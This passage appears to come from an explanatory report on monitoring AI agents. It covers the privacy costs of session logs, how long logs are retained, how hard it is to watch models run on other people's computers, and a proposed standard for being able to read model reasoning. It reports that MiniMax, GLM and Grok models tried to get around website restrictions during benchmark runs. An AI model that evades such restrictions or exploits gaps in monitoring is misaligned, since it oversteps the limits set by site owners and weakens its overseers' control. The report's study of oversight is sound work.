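The logs can expose people. A nurse who asks an agent about dosing errors in medical software may be worried about a mistake on her own ward, and an employee who looks up a company's incidents may be preparing a complaint. If all of Astra's tool use is monitored, software examines sessions like these. A developer can reduce the intrusion by letting staff see only flagged sessions and deleting the rest after a short time.

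However, early deletion makes past failures harder to investigate. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days, then in August it could not have found the January break-in. Developers can keep internal test transcripts longer than customers' conversations because the tests contain less private information, but deleting the conversations sooner would make slow-developing problems in customers' sessions harder to trace.

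The public visitor logs that helped the researchers identify OpenAI's agents can also reveal human readers. The researchers warn people that the wiki will publicly record their network addresses if they visit, and they left ordinary human visitors out of the data they released.

### Models that other people run

A developer can monitor a model only when it runs on systems the developer can see. If somebody downloads a model's weights and runs it on their own computers, the developer can't see what the model searches for, what it remembers or how it reasons. The person running it decides how much to log, if anything. A commercial search service would see the queries but not what the agent did with the results.

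Public traces are sometimes enough to identify the models. One of Transluce's volunteer investigations reports that MiniMax, GLM and Grok models tried to get around website restrictions during runs on public benchmarks, though it did not establish that any attempt succeeded. Identifying them depended on public evidence, which an agent that only reads would not leave.

Companies that host their own models may also differ in how much of the models' reasoning they can read. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) in September that other developers were likely to copy and extend the architecture OpenAI used in Astra, eventually producing models whose reasoning people could not follow at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide monitorability standard. Such a standard could bind the companies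 that adopted it, but it would not let them read the reasoning of a model that someone else had downloaded.
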